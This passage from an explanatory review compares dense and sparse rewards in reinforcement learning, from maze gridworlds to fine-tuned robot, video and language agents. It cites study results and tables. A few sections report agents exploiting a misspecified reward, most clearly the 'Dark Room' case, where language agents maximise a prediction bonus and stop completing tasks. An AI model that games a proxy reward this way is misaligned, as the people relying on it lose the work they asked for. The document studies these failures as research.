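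The reward sizes make the hunting example less clear than it looks. Catching a deer earns 100 and picking up the axe earns 1, so an agent with correct Q-values would still go after the deer. The trained agent may have stood still because dropping the axe loses 100. If it had rarely caught a deer, it may have learned more about that penalty than about the reward for finishing. Malegaonkar and colleagues saw something similar when agents that lost reward for leaving the path stayed on tiles they had learned were safe.

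In axe-making, the objective may have changed. To combine wood and metal, the agent has to drop one onto the other. If the penalty applies to that drop, the agent gains 100 for finishing the task but loses 100 for the drop, so it has almost no reason to finish. Co-Reyes and colleagues don't say whether the penalty applies there. The penalty also doesn't explain why the agent kept dropping the metal, since it should have lost 100 each time. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute the behaviour in both tasks to bias in the reward, but poor learning may also have contributed.

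The agent with the distance reward is also hard to classify, because this kind of reward can apparently both change the objective and leave the agent stuck. In hunting, the agent walked to the axe and then to the deer without picking up the axe or catching the deer. Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute this to rewarding proximity, which would be a changed objective. In the walled grid, the same kind of reward left the agent stuck in corners.

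The claim about generalisation depends on whether the distance reward changed the agent's objective or narrowed its exploration. An agent with a changed objective usually fails in its training environment too, so its failure in a new environment is not evidence of narrow exploration. To attribute the failure to narrow exploration, a study would have to show that the agent could do the task in training and failed only where it lacked experience.

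Co-Reyes and colleagues widened agents' experience in another way, by letting the environment change by itself. In the axe-making task, for example, workers moved to random neighbouring cells. These changes spread a randomly acting agent's experience over more states, and agents trained with them did much better in the original, static tasks. However, agents did worse when the probability of a change at each step was 50% than when it was 10%. Agents given a common exploration bonus but trained in an unchanging environment still struggled to make an axe.

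### Distances learned from experience

Shortest-path rewards need a map, which designers often don't have. The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a substitute called temporal distance. A neural network learns to predict how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, and the agent earns more reward in states that the network predicts are fewer steps from the goal. If the predictions are right, they include the steps needed to go around walls.

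Recent maze experiments suggest that networks can learn distances that account for walls, though not always fully. *ChronoSRL* (2026) placed a simulated ant in every free cell of a maze and compared the learned distance to the goal with the number of steps the ant took to reach it. In a U-shaped maze with the goal behind a wall, the learned distance followed the number of steps. Without the parts of the training objective that give the distance its geometry, the learned distance partly followed the straight-line distance instead.

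*Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compared networks that represent distance by placing states and goals in ordinary flat space with networks that use hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room for branching structures. On 20,000 pairs of states and goals, the hyperbolic version ranked goals by route length more consistently, and agents using it did better in mazes. Straight-line distance also tends to grow with route length, which makes a good overall match insufficient evidence, so the researchers also checked whether the network gave the larger distance to the goal with the longer route. The hyperbolic version again did better.

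These two methods show that an agent can learn a distance that accounts for walls. The hyperbolic network uses this distance as a Q-value, and the ant chooses its actions from other predictions. Neither method adds the distance to the task's reward, so they don't show how well it would work as a dense reward.

A learned distance used for shaping keeps changing as the network improves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that the best policy stays the same even if the potential changes during training. So a designer can start with a rough estimate and correct it later.

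An agent that learns the distance from its own experience, though, must first explore enough to learn a useful one. If it has only ever been on one side of a wall, it has no data on the way round, so the network has to extrapolate. The estimate may well be close to the straight-line distance, in which case the reward leads the agent back to the wall.

An agent could instead learn what counts as progress from videos of others doing the task. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network to estimate how far apart in time two video frames are, then rewards the agent at each step for the estimated progress from one frame to the next, and adds a sparse reward for success. If the videos show somebody walking around a wall, the network can learn that moving away from the goal is sometimes progress before the agent has found the route itself.

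## Robot, video and language models trained with denser rewards

Most of the agents in the mazes and gridworlds started with no knowledge of their task. Many newer systems instead use reinforcement learning to improve a model pretrained on large amounts of text, video or robot demonstrations. If dense rewards generally harmed generalisation, training with them should make these systems worse at handling new scenes and tasks. In the recent studies that changed little besides the reward, the denser reward mostly did as well as the sparser one or better. The exceptions include a dense reward that made language agents stop completing tasks altogether.

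Some of these rewards come at many steps, like the dense rewards in earlier cases. Others come only once, at the end, but give partial credit instead of all or nothing. Partial credit lets the model learn from failed attempts, though it doesn't identify which steps were good.

### A robot arm in altered scenes

In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The model had already learned the tasks from demonstrations. They tested it on scenes from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters familiar tasks, in this case by moving the camera or changing the starting configuration.

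The sparse reward was for completing the task. The dense version added a reward at each step for progress in the current phase:

- while reaching, for bringing the gripper closer to the object;
- while placing, for bringing the object closer to its destination;
- while leaving, for moving the gripper away from the object.

Within a phase, the penalty for moving the wrong way equals the reward for moving the right way, so an agent can't accumulate reward by moving in loops. The reward is based on straight-line distances, which trapped agents behind walls in the mazes, but a robot arm above a table can probably move over most obstacles.

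In the main comparison, the arm practised on a small sample of altered scenes before the test:

| Training | Success in altered scenes |
|---|---|
| Original model, no reinforcement learning | 81.00% |
| With added spatial information, no reinforcement learning | 83.25% |
| With spatial information, sparse reward | 77.50% |
| With spatial information, dense reward | 83.00% |
| The same, with extra exploration | 83.75% |

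The model trained with the dense reward scored 5.5 points higher than the one trained with the sparse reward, but no higher than the model without reinforcement learning. Training with the sparse reward reduced the model's existing robustness, and the dense reward prevented this loss. With 400 test episodes for each of two runs, chance variation in the test alone would typically shift the difference by about two points. Two runs are also too few to estimate reliably how much results vary between training runs.

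Pan and colleagues also tested arms that had not practised in the altered scenes. Success rose faster and more smoothly with the dense reward, but they give only curves, not final success rates. Their explanation is that an arm with a sparse reward and few successful attempts learns whatever visual cues happened to accompany success, which is nearly the reverse of the usual claim. They didn't measure how many different states the arm visited, so the experiment doesn't show whether the dense reward narrowed its exploration.

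### Videos that solve puzzles

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model is given a picture of a puzzle and generates a video of the solution, which a program checks against the rules. The puzzles include mazes and FlowFree, in which the model must join pairs of coloured dots with paths that don't overlap. The model learned first from videos of correct solutions and then from rewards.

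For mazes, the partial credit was a score for connecting the start to the goal, multiplied by a score for staying out of the walls. For FlowFree, it combined four scores, including how much of the grid the paths filled. The success rates on 1,000 new puzzles of each kind were:

| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for success only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
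| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The success-only figures are from after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, this model never left the range from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the model succeeded at the start. They trained it with GRPO, the method that compares a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

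where R is the attempt's reward. Under a success-only reward, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. With a success rate of p and groups of n attempts, the share of such groups is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

With 16 attempts per group, this gives 99.9% for the maze and 32% for FlowFree. The real shares are lower because some puzzles are harder than others. If the model always solves a few easy puzzles and never solves the rest, it learns nothing from any group. Partial credit avoids this problem because failed attempts can still get different scores.

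The formula doesn't explain why performance on FlowFree didn't improve at all, when up to a third of its groups could have been informative. The successes may have come from a few easy puzzles, or what the model learned from a rare success may have been of little use on other puzzles. The study also tested other kinds of visual puzzle, but not with the success-only model, so its results can't show which reward generalises further.

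### When a denser reward doesn't help either

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests the effect of the starting success rate more directly. On a task that the base model never solved, four training methods all failed, including two that gave credit for individual steps. These two estimated the value of a step by making further attempts from that point and counting successes. No attempt succeeded, so every step got an estimated value of zero. In a second setting, where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods worked.

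A dense reward can therefore replace early successes only if it adds information from another source, such as the rules of FlowFree or the tests for a piece of software. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used such tests to train a model to fix software bugs. The model's success rate rose from 4% to only 4.2% with a reward for passing all the tests, but to 22% with a reward for the share of tests it passed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that when early successes were rare, learning was faster and steadier if the model got credit for individual tests for even 100 steps before being rewarded only for passing them all.

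But more frequent rewards don't always help more. The *Practitioner's Guide* also trained a model on text-based games with a reward about every ten steps, every three steps or every step. With PPO, the success rates were 41%, 29% and 58% respectively, and 29% was no better than before training. With another algorithm, RLOO, they were 35%, 55% and 55%.

### Putting a document back in order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. The dense reward was the share of paragraphs in the right place, and the sparse reward was 1 for a perfect answer and 0 otherwise. Both rewards came at the end, so the comparison is between giving partial credit and giving none.

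The study then tested the models on RULER, which measures other long-text skills, such as tracking variables and answering questions. The two rewards led to similar scores for Llama-3.1-8B, but the sparse reward led to much lower scores for Qwen2.5-7B-1M. These results appear only in a chart, without exact figures.

The two rewards differ more when more paragraphs are missing. With two missing, they are identical, because an answer has either both in the right place or neither. With eight, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect but earns an average of 1/8 in partial credit. Training began with two missing paragraphs and worked up to eight, so the models often earned even the sparse reward at first, which may be why that reward was good enough for Llama.

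It's unclear why Qwen did worse. It had the higher RULER score before training, about 69 compared with 59, although it may not have been better at reordering paragraphs. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable, but they didn't test this. The result shows that a comparison on one model may not hold for another, even when the task and rewards are the same.

### Language agents that explored more

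Few studies of language agents compare step-level with outcome-only rewards and also measure both how varied the agent's behaviour is and how well it does on new tasks. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is one of them. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, its agents carried out household tasks such as finding a cup, heating it and putting it in a cabinet. After each attempt, a separate model estimated the probability that each step had made progress. Training then favoured steps that scored above the average for the same task.

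Fan and colleagues trained agents with and without this step credit, three times each, on the same sequences of games:

| Reward | Success in familiar rooms | Success in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| Outcome and step credit | 90.0% | 92.9% |

During testing, the outcome-only agents revisited places far more often than they went to new ones, while the agents with step credit did the opposite. In one new room, an agent with step credit found and heated a cup in nine steps. An outcome-only agent found a cup late and carried it around without heating it until its 50 steps ran out.

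This is nearly the opposite of what the claim about dense rewards predicts, but the reward favoured exploration. The scoring model was asked a question that counted useful new moves as progress, but not repeats or pointless returns to places already searched. The scoring model also supplied knowledge that the outcome-only agents never received. The experiment isolates the effect of adding this step reward, but an equally frequent reward for something else might have made the agents explore less.

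In a second task, a simulated web shop, the untrained agent often bought the wrong product, so buying scored below average and searching scored above it. Fan and colleagues noticed before training that this would teach the agent to search instead of buy, so they compared purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches. With this change, step credit raised success from 59.1% to 72.2%.

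*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that analyses data by writing code. It compared an outcome-only reward with one that gave half its weight to a second model's average score for the agent's steps. With the outcome-only reward, entropy (a measure of how evenly a model spreads its choices over possible next words) fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The agent trained with step scores was more accurate on two benchmarks, at 78.73% and 64.84%, and more often solved a problem at least once in three attempts.

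Here too, the reward protected exploration by giving half marks for correctable mistakes, such as a wrong file path. Entropy is only a rough measure of exploration, because an agent can phrase the same approach in many ways.

Outcome-only rewards can narrow a model's behaviour by themselves. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way give fewer different answers, even to problems they haven't solved. Concentrating on correct answers to some problems apparently makes the model's answers to others less varied. The epsilon-greedy agents on the 5 × 5 grid also narrowed their search without a dense reward.

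### The same attempts, scored differently

A reward can change what an agent experiences or what it learns from the same experience. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. Their agent handled customer requests for an online shop by looking up orders and changing a database. In each of five repetitions, they collected one batch of attempts and trained separate copies of the agent on it for a single update, so every copy learned from the same exploration.

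Before training, the agent averaged 0.522 on held-out tasks. Training with a reward for complete success lowered this to 0.484, while training with partial credit for correct database entries, applied equally to every turn, raised it to 0.563. A version of the partial credit with only three levels did almost as well. So a denser reward can improve performance on new tasks without changing exploration.

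Concentrating the partial credit on the turns where the database improved lowered the score to 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns did about as badly. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came in the one turn when the agent wrote its changes to the database. But the agent needed five to eight actions to succeed, including looking up the customer and the order. If only the final write earns credit, the agent learns nothing about the lookups it depended on.

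*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that outcome-only training can push a model's performance below its pretrained level. This happened on one of four families of logic task, in which the model has to infer an explanation. Giving even 20% of the reward weight to the reasoning steps prevented it.

Sparse rewards outperform dense ones in some comparisons, but not always because of the reward. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), an agent reached 68% with a sparse reward and 54% with a dense one. The sparse run also used a learning rate three times as high, and the paper attributes 70% of the gap to the higher learning rate.

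### A dense reward that stopped agents from working

The clearest counterexample is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). At each step, the agent predicted its next observation and earned a small reward if its accuracy had improved since the previous step. The theorem that potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged doesn't apply here, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions. The rewards resemble potential-based shaping in that they add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

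All eleven runs that kept this reward under GRPO's usual scaling collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Wang traces the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same advantages. As long as no attempt succeeds, shrinking the reward therefore does not weaken the agent's training to predict well.

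Wang's experiments support this. Reducing the reward to a tenth of its size didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the division did, and agents then did about as well as those with no prediction reward. The same division probably helped in FlowFree, where small differences between failed attempts reflected progress on the puzzle. In Wang's experiments, the differences reflected how predictable the agent had made its surroundings.

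### Why these results differ from the mazes

One likely reason is that a pretrained model can already do much of the task. The robot arm succeeded in 81% of the altered scenes before any reinforcement learning, so it didn't have to learn to pick things up from scratch. The main risk was that training would damage the skills it already had.

The *Practitioner's Guide* tested how much such a head start matters in text-based games. After 5,000 practice episodes and no demonstrations, a model solved 12% of a harder set of games. After 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, it solved 59%. The demonstrations alone brought it to 53%, so most of its ability to cope with harder games came from them. But the comparison didn't vary the density of the reward, and the studies of starting success rates show only when a sparse reward is too rare to learn from. Neither tests whether pretraining protects a model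 against a misleading or narrow dense reward. To find out, researchers would have to give sparse and dense rewards to models with and without pretraining.

Training also covered many scenes or puzzles, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising one rewarded route. There is good evidence that variety helps. In the *Practitioner's Guide*, agents trained on four types of household task succeeded in 80% of new tasks of all types, against 59% for agents trained on one. *LIBERO-Plus* fine-tuned a robot model on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in varied scenes, and the model succeeded in 79.6% of the altered tasks, more than any other model compared. But the first experiment didn't compare reward densities and the second used no rewards, so neither shows that variety makes dense rewards safer.

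The third explanation is about what the dense reward measures. A trail of crumbs marks particular cells in one maze and becomes useless or misleading once the goal moves, whereas a reward for bringing the gripper closer to the object still works wherever the object is, as long as the robot can see it. The web shop and the prediction reward show that what a dense reward measures can matter more than how often it comes, but in both cases the problem was with the training task itself. None of these studies compared two equally frequent rewards that both worked in training, one tied to fixed places and the other to progress that carries over. With the robot arm, researchers could reward one group of agents for passing fixed points on the way to the object and another for getting closer to it, then move the object and test both.
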